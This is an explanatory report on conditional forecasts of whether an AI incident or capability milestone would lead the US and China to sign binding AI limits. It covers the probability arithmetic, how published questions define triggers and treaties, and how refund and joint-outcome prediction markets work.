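# Conditional forecasts of AI treaties: if a major incident or capability milestone occurs, will states sign binding limits?

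## What these questions ask and who asks them

A conditional forecast is an estimate of how likely one event is if another happens. In AI governance, forecasters use such estimates to judge whether a disaster caused by AI, or a leap in what AI can do, would lead governments to accept limits on the technology under international law. For example, a forecaster might ask, "If an AI-caused event kills at least 50 people before 2030, will the US and China sign binding limits on AI development within three years?"

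The trigger is the event in the "if" part. Here it is an incident, but it can also be a capability milestone, such as the first AI system able to do the work of a human AI researcher. The outcome is the event whose probability the forecaster estimates, in this case two signatures on binding limits. The deadline has two parts. The incident must happen before 2030, and the signatures must follow within three years, so the last possible date for them is the end of 2032.

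Binding limits are obligations under international law that restrict how anyone develops or uses AI. Joint declarations, dialogues and hotlines do not qualify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would restrict dangerous AI research and cap the size of training runs, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run takes. Because the parties do not trust each other, they would verify the cap by tracking AI chips.

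The United States and China have no such treaty. By late 2026 they had a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and had agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but he described an understanding between the two leaders, not a treaty (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). International responses to AI are also "overwhelmingly non-binding," according to the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's review essay *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026). One exception is the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in 2024. It is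 binding, but it does not cap AI development, and China took no part in negotiating it.

### Three probabilities and how they fit together

In formulas, I stands for the trigger and T for the outcome. P(T) is the probability that the two countries sign, whether or not the incident occurs. P(T|I), read as "the probability of T given I", is the probability that they sign if the incident occurs, and P(T|not I) is the probability that they sign if it does not.

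A reader new to the notation can picture 100 equally likely futures. If P(I) is 20%, the incident happens in 20 of them. If P(T|I) is 30%, the two countries sign a treaty in 6 of those 20. If P(T|not I) is 10%, they also sign in 8 of the other 80. They therefore sign in 14 of the 100 futures, so P(T) is 14%.

| | Treaty | No treaty | All futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| No incident | 8 | 72 | 80 |
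| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

Written as an equation, the same count is:

P(T) = P(I) × P(T|I) + P(not I) × P(T|not I)

0.14 = 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.10

The numbers are only illustrative, but the equation holds for any coherent set of forecasts. T must be the same event whether or not an incident happens. "Within three years" has no starting point without an incident, so the question writer has to set one closing date for both cases, such as the end of 2032.

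In the table, the incident triples the chance of a treaty, and the conditional gap, P(T|I) minus P(T|not I), is a large 20 percentage points. Yet 8 of the 14 treaties occur in futures without an incident, because those futures are so much more common, and 14 of the 20 futures with an incident end without a treaty. Someone can therefore consistently believe that a crisis would make governments far more willing to sign, that it would probably still not produce a treaty, and that a treaty, if it came, would probably come without one.

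P(T) alone shows none of this. A second forecaster who thinks incidents make no difference might put both P(T|I) and P(T|not I) at 14%. Their P(T) would also be 14%, and they might agree with the first forecaster that P(I) is 20%. When the forecasting platform Metaculus launched its paired questions in *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), one reason it gave was that two people can agree on how likely each of two events is while holding very different views of how the events are related.

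The equation can also be used to check whether forecasts are consistent. P(T) can never be smaller than P(I) × P(T|I), because P(T) includes the chance of a treaty following an incident. A forecaster who gives a treaty a 5% chance overall and an incident a 50% chance cannot put P(T|I) above 10%. If they also believe an incident would probably lead to a treaty, they must revise at least one of these estimates. The research organisation Ought ran a set of paired questions on Metaculus, called the *conditional series*, partly to check for consistency in this way. Its other motive was that every decision already contains a conditional forecast, whether or not the person deciding has stated it.

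### Why anyone asks

Many people in AI governance expect that governments will act only after a shock. Chesterman argues from history that there would have been no League of Nations without the First World War and no United Nations without the Second. He acknowledges that states sometimes move quickly without a catastrophe, as they did to protect the ozone layer, but he sees no consensus on AI and even less willingness to coordinate.

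The field calls the hoped-for shock a warning shot: an event short of global catastrophe that makes extreme AI risks vivid to governments or the public. The idea recurred throughout a two-day workshop that Metaculus held with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Aldred (2023), in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop*, reports that participants repeatedly argued that a moderate catastrophe could win enough support to pass existing proposals that no politician would back today.

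One of the workshop's scenarios follows events from an incident to a treaty. A terrorist cell uses a language model to run an automated blackmail campaign against politicians in several countries. Resignations follow, along with several suicides and an assassination. Investigators uncover the campaign, the press covers little else, and the United States begins to push for a treaty that bans training runs above roughly 10^28 FLOP. China, which is at least five years behind and needs AI chips, resists at first but gives way because access to the chip supply chain depends on joining. In this scenario, bringing China in requires both publicity and something the United States can offer.

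A plan that relies on such a sequence implicitly assumes a probability for it. Suppose a group spends its money on drafting treaty text and verification methods so that they are ready when the shock comes. With the numbers above, the work is useful in the 6 futures out of 100 where an incident happens and the two countries then sign. If P(T|I) were 3% instead of 30%, that would fall to fewer than 1 in 100, and the group might do better to work on making governments more responsive, or on safeguards that need no treaty. P(T|not I) also matters, because the closer it is to P(T|I), the weaker the case for holding anything back until a crisis.

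Researchers who take warning shots seriously do not assume that one would automatically lead to a response. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as open problems which events could serve as warning shots, which decision makers each would matter to, and how a warning shot can "translate into useful changes". It suggests studying these questions through historical cases. It also raises the possibility of staging controlled demonstrations to convince people before a real accident does.

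### When the treaty is the condition

Forecasters also ask the reverse question, which is how likely a catastrophe would be if states signed a treaty and how likely it would be if they did not. Because both kinds of question mention a treaty, readers can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other. For example, a forecaster can think that a treaty would remove most of the risk from AI and also that no state will ever sign it.

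Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record, worked on the reverse question of how a policy would affect risk. A funding application on Manifund, a site where donors back charitable projects, describes the team's forecasts for two policies. One was a six-month moratorium on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The other was a draft treaty that would ban large training runs and require large clusters of AI chips to be dismantled. According to the application, the treaty was drafted early so that governments would have a good model once they started work on one. Marcus Abramovitch, who backed the project, doubted that forecasting in such areas differs much from guessing and attaching numbers to make the guess look credible. His doubt applies equally to forecasts of whether states will sign a treaty.

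The 2023 workshop asked both kinds of question, mostly about US policy. One reverse question was about a rule to stop AI agents from using the interfaces that let software call language models. Aldred reports that participants put the chance of such agents recursively improving themselves at 90% without the rule and 67% with it. They thought the rule was unlikely to be adopted, which is the usual problem with policies that look good on the reverse question alone.

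The expected benefit of a crisis-driven treaty is the chance that states sign one multiplied by how much it would reduce the risk of catastrophe. If a treaty would cut that risk by 5 percentage points, and there is a 6% chance that an incident occurs and a treaty follows, the expected benefit is 0.3 percentage points. The rest of this report covers the chance that states sign.

### Who makes the forecasts

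On Metaculus, users enter probabilities and the site combines them into a community forecast. Users compete for accuracy scores and don't bet money. Several questions ask about an agreement without any condition, including whether the US and China will agree before 2029 to limit frontier AI development, and whether they will sign a treaty before 2030 limiting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. Useful questions that link an incident to a response are harder to find. One in the collection *Forecasting AI Futures* asks whether the policy response will be insufficient if AI kills more than a million people before 2050, which calls for a judgment of quality rather than a forecast of a particular treaty. A pair of conditional questions on Metaculus does ask about a US–China AI treaty, but the condition is a ban or forced sale of TikTok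 in the United States.

Prediction markets use trading instead of surveys. On Polymarket and Kalshi, people use real money to trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 14 cents implies a probability of roughly 14%. Manifold works similarly but uses play money and lets any user open a market, which explains why unusual AI questions appear there. One Manifold market, which the site Mantic displays, concerns an international moratorium on frontier AI and counts only restrictions that are binding or enforced. Another covers whether AI will cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 deaths, which could serve as the trigger. Separate markets like these give P(T) and P(I), but those two numbers do not determine P(T|I), as the pair of forecasters who agreed on 14% showed.

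Expert panels put the same questions to a chosen group. The Forecasting Research Institute, which builds on the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, runs panels on AI, nuclear risk and biological weapons, and lists conditional forecasts of policy among its main activities in *About FRI*. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The threshold of 50 deaths in the opening example comes from this panel. In the survey behind *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which ran in May and June 2026, the institute asked for the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. It also asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. For many questions, respondents gave separate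 answers for slow and rapid AI progress, which is close to making a conditional forecast with a capability milestone as the trigger.

Workshops are smaller, and participants have time to argue. In the 2023 workshop, around 20 professional forecasters and subject experts started from four scenarios for 2030, identified the developments most likely to lead to each, and turned those into forecasting questions. On average, only five or six people answered each question. Aldred reports the medians and asks readers to treat them as having "low to moderate resilience". With so few answers, one participant changing their mind could shift the published figure.

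## Defining the trigger, the treaty and the deadline

On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's AI models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Two days earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had closed its survey on AI risks, which asked when a major government would restrict a release. The directive did not count because the question covered only a system's initial public release, and both models were already out. A forecaster could therefore have correctly expected governments to intervene soon and still received no credit on this question.

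A conditional question about a treaty must define both the trigger and the outcome. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, lists five things that every conditional forecast must specify: the condition, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the places and people covered, and the role AI must play in causing the harm. Published questions about AI incidents and treaties specify these very differently, and some leave them open.

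### Incidents

At the 2023 Metaculus workshop, participants estimated how a "moderate catastrophe" would change the chance of new AI policy. Aldred's footnote defines a moderate catastrophe as a disaster, or several within 30 days, that prompts a public statement of concern from a senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council. A statement from any cabinet member, such as a British minister, is enough. The footnote sets no minimum for deaths or damage and doesn't require AI to have caused the disaster.

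The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel used a harm threshold instead, set at 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The event had to be "AI-driven", which respondents interpreted broadly. They most often expected AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by incidents involving military systems. Fewer expected transport accidents or people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

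The Manifold market on an AI incident causing $1 billion of losses or 100 deaths, as Mantic displays it, defines causation in the most detail. The incident must be a direct consequence of the AI's decisions, actions or output, and it must pass a but-for test, meaning that it would not have happened without the AI. Ordinary software bugs and narrow systems such as speech recognition do not count. The event counts if a person tells an AI to cause a disaster and leaves the planning to it, but not if the person plans the disaster and uses the AI as a research assistant. The market's creator plans to cancel the question in some intermediate cases. Damage from several incidents cannot be added together, although one of the listed examples, a chatbot that persuades 100 people to kill themselves, looks more like a series of events than a single one.

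The thresholds also weigh lives against money differently. Manifold counts each death as $10 million of damage. The panel treats 50 deaths as equivalent to $100 billion, or $2 billion each. The two definitions therefore disagree about quite ordinary disasters:

| Event | Workshop | Panel | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI pilot crashes an airliner, killing 60 people and doing $200 million in other damage | Yes, if a senior official voices concern | Yes | No (total $800 million) |
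| An AI-led cyberattack costs $5 billion and kills no one | Yes, if a senior official voices concern | No | Yes |
| Terrorists who used a chatbot for background research kill 200 people | Yes, if a senior official voices concern | Depends on the reading of "AI-driven" | No |

Other sources' definitions differ by more. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an expert survey, catastrophic harm means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. The dollar threshold matches the panel's, but the death threshold is 20,000 times higher. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* requires only $100 million in damage, but the AI must have acted outside its developers' intentions or human oversight. A forecast of what governments would do "after a major AI incident" could refer to any of these definitions.

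A but-for test is hard to apply. Skilled attackers might have broken into the same network without AI, only more slowly. If an AI system runs a power grid, almost any blackout will involve its decisions, including blackouts that a human operator would also have caused. Abaluck's example uses a looser test, which requires only that access to the model be a "substantial contributing factor". That would cover more cases of misuse, but two honest judges could easily disagree about what is substantial.

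The workshop's definition avoids much of this difficulty, because a minister's statement is public and has a date. But the statement and a treaty are both government responses, possibly by the same government, so the trigger already contains part of the outcome. In the previous section's 100 futures, an incident occurs in 20, and 6 of those 20 have a treaty. Suppose that senior officials voice concern in 12 of the 20, and that all 6 treaties fall among those 12, since a government that ignores a disaster is unlikely to negotiate over it. P(T|I) is 30% if harm defines the trigger, but 50% (6 in 12) if the official statement does. The 8 futures in which officials stayed silent then count as futures without a trigger, which lowers P(T|not I) from 10% to 9%. The conditional gap grows from 20 percentage points to 41, although the same things happen in every future.

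Most serious disasters would meet the workshop's low threshold, so the distortion may have been small. But a threshold that low also includes events that worry only one minister.

Harm thresholds leave out near misses. If police arrest a group days before it plans to release a virus designed with AI, no one dies, but governments might take the plot more seriously than a plane crash. A question writer who wants to include such cases has to describe them separately.

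### Capability milestones

Unlike most incidents, a capability milestone often has no clear date, because models improve in steps, experts disagree about which step matters, and a company can reach a milestone long before outsiders know. In the 2026 survey, some respondents saw Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that dangerous capabilities already existed. Others looked at the same facts and expected government restrictions much later.

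Benchmark scores are the easiest milestones to date. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below a set level. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists predicted when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos, which doubled the official record. The model could do these tasks before anyone measured it, so the date of such a trigger is the date of a test rather than the date the model gained the ability.

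A benchmark can also be easy to check but uninformative. In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration of AI progress was by 2029, first unconditionally and then under several conditions. One condition was a score above human level on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks. Neither group considered this condition very informative, since many participants already expected AI to reach that level by 2027. One participant noted that developers would end up training for the test. When the condition was that AI outperforms people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, close to the experts' 20.5%. That condition is more informative but much harder to verify.

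If forecasters are almost certain that a milestone will occur, the probability of a treaty given the milestone, P(T|I), can hardly differ from the overall probability of a treaty, P(T), so the condition adds almost no information.

Some question writers let a group of people decide whether the milestone has arrived. The 2026 panel's AGI question depends on whether more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists. The question defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A vote gives the milestone a date, and the words "commercially available" exclude secret systems. That exclusion is a problem for a treaty question, because two governments that had seen a classified demonstration might sign limits years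 before any product met the standard. The treaty would then appear to have come without a trigger.

Forecasters can interpret the same written standard differently. In METR's pilot, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on whether it meant that. A median across such a group combines forecasts based on different interpretations.

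A scenario describes the overall state of the world rather than a single achievement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave respondents three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and some household robots can load a dishwasher. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI can surpass the best human minds and compress years of research into months or less. The moderate scenario falls between these two. The panel will resolve the question by voting in December 2030 on which scenario fits best.

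Yarrow Bouchard criticized this question, arguing that its "slow" world already assumes a lot of progress and so may anchor respondents too high. Forecasters on Metaculus, for example, did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. The three options do cover every possible future, because respondents choose the best match, and "slow" would still be the best match for a world with even less progress. But a reader who sees only the label "slow" would not guess how much progress it includes.

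The other criticism was that the original report misdescribed its numbers. It stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, by a critic writing as titotal, pointed out that the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030, which is a predicted share of votes rather than a probability. Even asking for the probability that the panel picks "rapid" would give a different answer from asking for the probability of rapid progress, because the panel could be wrong. Suppose an expert puts rapid progress at 23%, and thinks the panel would pick "rapid" 90% of the time if it happened and 20% of the time if it didn't. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or about 36%. The institute corrected its wording but defended asking a question that it could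 later score. titotal accepted the need for scoring but recommended also asking directly for the probability of rapid progress. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so it is unclear which version the respondents answered.

Using these scenarios as triggers for a treaty raises two more difficulties. First, "rapid" and "slow" do not cover every outcome, as I and not I do, so the equation for P(T) needs a third term for the moderate scenario. P(T|rapid) minus P(T|slow) compares two extremes, which will usually make the trigger look more important than a yes-or-no comparison would. Second, the treaty could cause the outcome that is supposed to be its trigger. If states sign a strict cap on training in 2028, AI may progress slowly because of it, and the panel will then vote "slow" in 2030.

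### Treaties

Metaculus has hosted two nearly identical questions about a US–China treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development. In October 2024, forecasters on *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* gave 20% for 2030. In January 2025, forecasters on *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, which requires only that the two countries sign one, gave 35%. The higher forecast is consistent with the looser requirement, but the difference cannot all be attributed to wording, because the second question had only 19 forecasters and the readings were three months apart.

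Signing a treaty normally shows that a government approves the text and intends to move toward ratification. By ratifying, the state agrees to be bound, which in the United States requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The treaty enters into force when its own conditions are met, often a minimum number of ratifications, and only then are the states that ratified it parties in the full legal sense. These steps can be decades apart. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it and it has never entered into force. It would count as a success if the forecast were about signing a treaty, but not if it were about being party to one.

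The phrase "controls or monitors" also covers a treaty that sets no limits, such as one under which each country inspects the other's largest training runs. The 2023 workshop's question about a US–China treaty covered only mutual transparency over such runs. Monitoring may well be a first step towards limits, because nobody can enforce a cap without it, but the two need separate forecasts, and the forecast for monitoring should be higher.

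"Agreement" is an even looser term. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reported that the two powers had "agreed for the first time" on this. An analysis from the think tank Brookings calls the same event a mutual declaration that fell short of a formal agreement. The answer to the Metaculus question on whether the two countries will "reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development" before 2029 therefore depends heavily on what counts as an agreement under its criteria.

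Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* is much stricter about substance. By the end of 2033, states must have halted the training or deployment of frontier systems beyond some threshold, or imposed strict limits meant to prevent AGI, with real enforcement such as chip controls or inspections. If it is unclear whether they intend to enforce the limits, the default answer is no. Coordinated national policies count even without a treaty. For a yes, either the US, China, the EU and the UK must all adopt the moratorium, or a smaller coalition must adopt it and commit to enforcing it on everyone else, with sanctions or export controls and credible threats of escalation. A US-led coalition that threatened China over its AI projects could meet the second condition, so a yes would not necessarily mean that the US and China had cooperated.

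A few imaginary agreements show how far the definitions diverge. The first column goes by the wording of the Metaculus title.

| Agreement | Metaculus, "signed by" | Manifold moratorium | Binding limits signed by both the US and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US and China sign a treaty to inspect each other's training runs, with no cap | Yes | No | No |
| The US and China alone sign a treaty capping training runs | Yes | No, unless they also commit to enforcing it on others | Yes |
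| The US and its allies cap training and threaten China if it does not comply | No | Yes | No |
| The US and China sign a treaty banning AI from nuclear launch decisions | Unclear | No | Yes |

Another Manifold market, on a global slowdown by the end of 2027, resolves yes if any two of three conditions are met. One condition is an agreement signed by at least three of the top five AI-producing countries. The signatories need not include both the US and China, and the market could resolve yes without an agreement if the other two conditions are met.

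Even a question restricted to treaties can be too specific or too loose. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposals whose lowest training thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, and several of these would have states revise the threshold regularly. A question that named one number would exclude treaties that plainly limit AI. Loose wording creates a different problem with framework conventions, in which states first accept general obligations and fill in the details later through protocols. Signing such a convention could satisfy "signed a treaty on AI" years before anyone had agreed to a limit.

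### Two clocks

Most published questions use a fixed calendar date as the deadline. The workshop's participants, for instance, estimated the chance of US limits on computing power by 2025 if a moderate catastrophe happened before then. A catastrophe in December 2024 would have met the condition and left the government a few weeks to act.

A fixed deadline can lower the forecast substantially. Suppose the trigger is equally likely at any moment from the start of 2027 to the end of 2032, a treaty must be signed by the end of 2032, and no treaty can be ready in less than two years. There is then a one-in-three chance that the trigger comes too late. If P(T|I) would be 30% with enough time, the forecast should be 20%, and someone who overlooked the deadline might conclude that crises have little influence.

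The alternative is to set the deadline a fixed number of years after the trigger, so that governments have the same amount of time to sign a treaty after any incident. This suits a question about how governments react. But nobody knows in advance when the question will close, and the no-incident half of a conditional pair has no deadline. A compromise is to stop accepting triggers some years before the outcome's deadline. If incidents count until the end of 2029 and signatures until the end of 2032, governments have at least three years to respond to any incident, and both halves of the pair close on the same day. The time allowed still varies, since governments would have almost six years after an early incident.

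### A treaty signed before the trigger

All of this assumes that the crisis comes before the treaty, but the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory has proposed the reverse. It outlined its Conditional AI Safety Treaty in Time magazine in November 2024, and Scholefield and colleagues set out the terms in 2025. The signatories, including at least the US and China, would require audits of every model above a compute threshold. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would judge the results. If they found an unacceptable risk, such as humans losing control of a system, the states would have to make sure that its development paused.

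According to a 2025 opinion piece in the South China Morning Post, a conditional treaty solves the problem of not knowing whether AGI is a few years or a decade away. It would require little of governments until the danger is close, so those that would refuse a pause today might accept a promise to pause later.

This design reverses the sequence forecasters usually assume, because the countries sign before the trigger occurs. If the two countries signed in 2028 and the institutes found an unacceptable risk in 2031, the pause would begin as intended. But a question asking whether states will sign binding limits within three years after AI crosses a danger threshold would resolve no, because the countries had already signed.

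Forecasters still need questions about incidents under this proposal. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the public and policymakers may respond only to evidence of concrete harm, and they recommend incident reporting partly to build support. An incident might therefore persuade states to sign, while a different event, the institutes' finding, would activate the pause. A question writer has to specify which of the two is the trigger.

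### A model question

The following wording tries to avoid these problems:

> If an AI-caused incident kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029, will the United States and China both sign, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2032, a treaty that sets binding limits on AI?

Its partner begins "If no AI-caused incident kills..." and is otherwise identical. The rules and the reasons for them are:

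- An incident is AI-caused if, without an AI system's decisions, actions or output, it would not have happened or would have stayed below the threshold. The second half of the test covers attacks that AI makes much worse. Deliberate misuse counts, since it could alarm governments as much as an accident. Strikes that a military intended do not, because AI-guided weapons could kill 50 people in a war without anyone seeing a failure of AI.
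- The harm must come from one event or from connected events within 30 days. This gives the trigger a date and keeps out losses that build up slowly, such as those from fraud.
- The threshold matches the 2026 panel's, so forecasters can start from its estimates of P(I). They should probably adjust downwards, because the causal test here is stricter than "AI-driven".
- Three judges, named in advance, decide on causation by majority vote before 1 July 2030, using public evidence. If the evidence is too thin, they vote no. No government has to voice concern or publish a finding, which keeps official reactions out of the trigger.
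- Signature is enough, provided both governments sign the same text. It shows a political decision, and waiting for the Senate could push the answer past any useful deadline. The judges record ratification and entry into force separately.
- A treaty is a written agreement that both governments intend to be binding under international law, whatever its title. This excludes joint statements such as the one on nuclear weapons, and arrangements such as the 2026 incident channel unless the two governments put them into such a form.
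- Binding limits means that at least one provision forbids or caps some way of developing or using AI. Inspection and reporting duties are not enough by themselves. The rule names no FLOP figure, because any figure would exclude some genuine limits.
- Limits that apply only once AI crosses a future threshold also count, if the text states who decides that this has happened and what must then stop. Without this rule the Conditional AI Safety Treaty might not qualify, and without its last part an empty promise might.
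- A signature counts whether it comes before or after the incident, and the judges record the order. Both halves of the pair then have the same outcome, as the equation for P(T) requires. Anyone interested only in how governments respond to a crisis can set aside the treaties that came first.

For a capability milestone, only the trigger changes. It could be the first survey, published by the end of 2029, in which more than half of a named expert panel agree that AGI exists under a written definition. The trigger date is the survey's publication date, even if the experts believe the system is already a year old, because disputes about when a capability first appeared could otherwise continue past the question's deadline.

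## How conditional markets and paired questions work

On a web page dated April 1996, the economist Robin Hanson described two ways to bet on a conditional question. His example in *Policy Markets* was whether the United States would go to war if voters re-elected Bill Clinton. People could make bets on war that would be called off if Clinton lost, or trade separate assets for each combination of election result and war or peace. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson traces the idea of using such prices to guide decisions to an article he published in 1999. He calls the idea "futarchy" when governments apply it.

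Both designs also work for AI incidents and treaties, and Metaculus offers a third design that involves no betting. The examples below use the model question and, unless stated otherwise, the numbers from the 100 futures: a 20% chance of an incident, and a 30% chance of a treaty if an incident happens or 10% if it does not.

### Refund markets

In a refund market on the first half of the model question, a "treaty" share pays $1 if the incident happens and the United States and China sign, and nothing if it happens and they do not. If 2029 ends without an incident, the platform reverses every trade and buyers get their money back.

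Suppose a trader who believes the numbers above can buy a share for 25 cents. In 6 futures out of 100 they gain 75 cents, in 14 they lose 25 cents, and in the other 80 they get a refund. Their average profit is:

0.06 × 75 − 0.14 × 25 + 0.80 × 0 = 1 cent

It is worth buying, and purchases like this push the price up. At 35 cents the same calculation gives an average loss of 1 cent, so the trader would rather sell. At 30 cents it gives exactly zero. Traders with these beliefs therefore stop trading when the price reaches 30 cents, which is P(T|I). For any price x, in dollars:

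expected profit = P(I) × (P(T|I) − x)

The chance of an incident affects a trader's expected profit but not the break-even price. In practice the price will only approximate P(T|I), because traders disagree, dislike risk and may have better uses for money that the market could hold for years. A second market, which refunds trades if the incident happens, should settle near P(T|not I), or 10 cents. The difference between the two prices is the conditional gap.

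Refunds also undo traders' earlier profits. According to Manifold's *Market details*, a guide to the play-money site, cancelling a market reverses all its transactions, including profits from selling shares. Someone who bought treaty shares at 20 cents and sold them at 30 after a near miss would have to give back the 10-cent profit if no incident followed.

One real market of this kind was Manifold's *If the TikTok ban takes effect, will ByteDance divest it*. Traders gave a 64% chance that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, would shut the app down in the United States and a 36% chance that it would sell it. The market resolved N/A in July 2025, so traders got their play money back and the 64% forecast could not be scored.

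Some users wanted Manifold to replace these reversals with "N/A shares", which would pay out when a market resolves N/A. Traders gave the site a 5% chance of adopting them by the end of 2025. The idea is sound because a refund is equivalent to a second contract. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Sun, Hanson and colleagues, 2012) shows that a refundable share bought at price x has the same payoffs as two ordinary contracts, one paying $1 if both events happen and one paying x if the condition fails. In the treaty example, the first contract costs 6 cents. The second has an 80% chance of paying 30 cents, so it costs 24 cents. Together they cost 30 cents, the price of the refundable share.

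### Joint-outcome shares

A platform can also sell contracts on the combinations directly and give no refunds. The treaty question needs four:

| Contract pays $1 if there is | Price |
|---|---|
| An incident and a treaty | 6 cents |
| An incident and no treaty | 14 cents |
| No incident and a treaty | 8 cents |
| No incident and no treaty | 72 cents |

Exactly one of these four contracts will pay $1, so the platform can sell a full set for $1 without risk. If the four prices add up to only 97 cents, a trader can buy one of each for a guaranteed profit of 3 cents, and that buying pushes the total back towards $1.

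No contract has P(T|I) as its price, but the first two prices give it as a ratio:

P(T|I) = 6 / (6 + 14) = 30%

Similarly, P(T|not I) is 8 / (8 + 72), or 10%. The prices also give a P(I) of 20% and a P(T) of 14%, so one market provides every number in the equation from the first section.

*Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes a trade for someone who may have a view on diplomacy but not on AI accidents. Suppose the trader thinks 30% is too low. They exchange 30 pairs of the two incident contracts, worth 20 cents a pair, for 100 "incident and treaty" contracts, worth 6 cents each, so both sides of the trade are worth $6. If no incident happens, all these contracts are worthless and the trade makes no difference. If an incident happens, the trader ends up $70 better off with a treaty and $30 worse off without one. Buying 100 refundable shares at 30 cents each would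 produce the same gains and losses.

### Small errors when the trigger is unlikely

The ratio becomes unreliable when the incident is improbable. Suppose an incident has a 5% chance and P(T|I) is 40%. The correct prices are then 2 cents for "incident and treaty" and 3 cents for "incident and no treaty". The table shows what happens if one or both prices are off by a cent.

| Incident and treaty | Incident and no treaty | Implied P(T\|I) |
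|---|---|---|
| 2 cents (correct) | 3 cents (correct) | 40% |
| 3 cents | 3 cents | 50% |
| 1 cent | 3 cents | 25% |
| 3 cents | 2 cents | 60% |
| 1 cent | 4 cents | 20% |

In the last two rows the errors cancel, so the four contracts still add up to $1 and offer no riskless profit. But depending on the row, a reader could conclude that a crisis makes a treaty likely or quite unlikely. When the implied P(I) is correct, as it is in these two rows, the error in P(T|I) equals the error in the price divided by P(I). A one-cent error therefore shifts P(T|I) by 20 percentage points when the chance of an incident is 5%, but by only 5 points when the chance is 20%.

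A refund market has the same problem, even though it displays P(T|I) directly. If the price is 60 cents when it should be 40, a trader who sells a share expects to earn only one cent (0.05 × 20 cents), because the trade is refunded unless the incident occurs. Paired questions offer the same reward for correcting a 20-point error, and in both designs the error remains if nobody makes the effort for a cent.

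### Automated market makers

A trader who wants to buy needs someone willing to sell, and Hanson calls the lack of such partners the thin market problem. If one person knows something about a subject and everyone else is aware of their own ignorance, nobody will trade with that person, and the price in an ordinary market will never reflect what that person knows. The problem is worse for conditional questions because there are so many of them. In his 2002 slides *Conditional Markets*, Hanson estimates that N events have roughly N squared possible conditionals, so 100 events would give about 10,000.

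Hanson's solution starts from a scoring rule, a formula that pays a forecaster according to the probability they gave to what happened. A rule is proper if forecasters get the highest expected payment by reporting what they believe. The logarithmic rule, for example, pays b × ln(r) plus a constant, where r is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome and b sets the size of the stakes. In Hanson's version, anyone can change the current forecast, and they receive the score of their new forecast minus the score of the one they replaced. This makes the rule work as an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to trade.

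Suppose the program's current P(T|I) is 20% and b is $100. A trader raises it to 30%:

- If an incident and a treaty happen, the trader gains 100 × ln(0.30/0.20), or $40.55.
- If an incident happens without a treaty, they lose $13.35, because 100 × ln(0.70/0.80) is −13.35.
- If no incident happens, they neither gain nor lose.

If 30% is right and an incident has a 20% chance, the trade earns 56 cents on average, and nobody else has to be trading that day. The money comes from a sponsor. With four combinations that start out equally likely, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln 4, or about $139, however many people trade.

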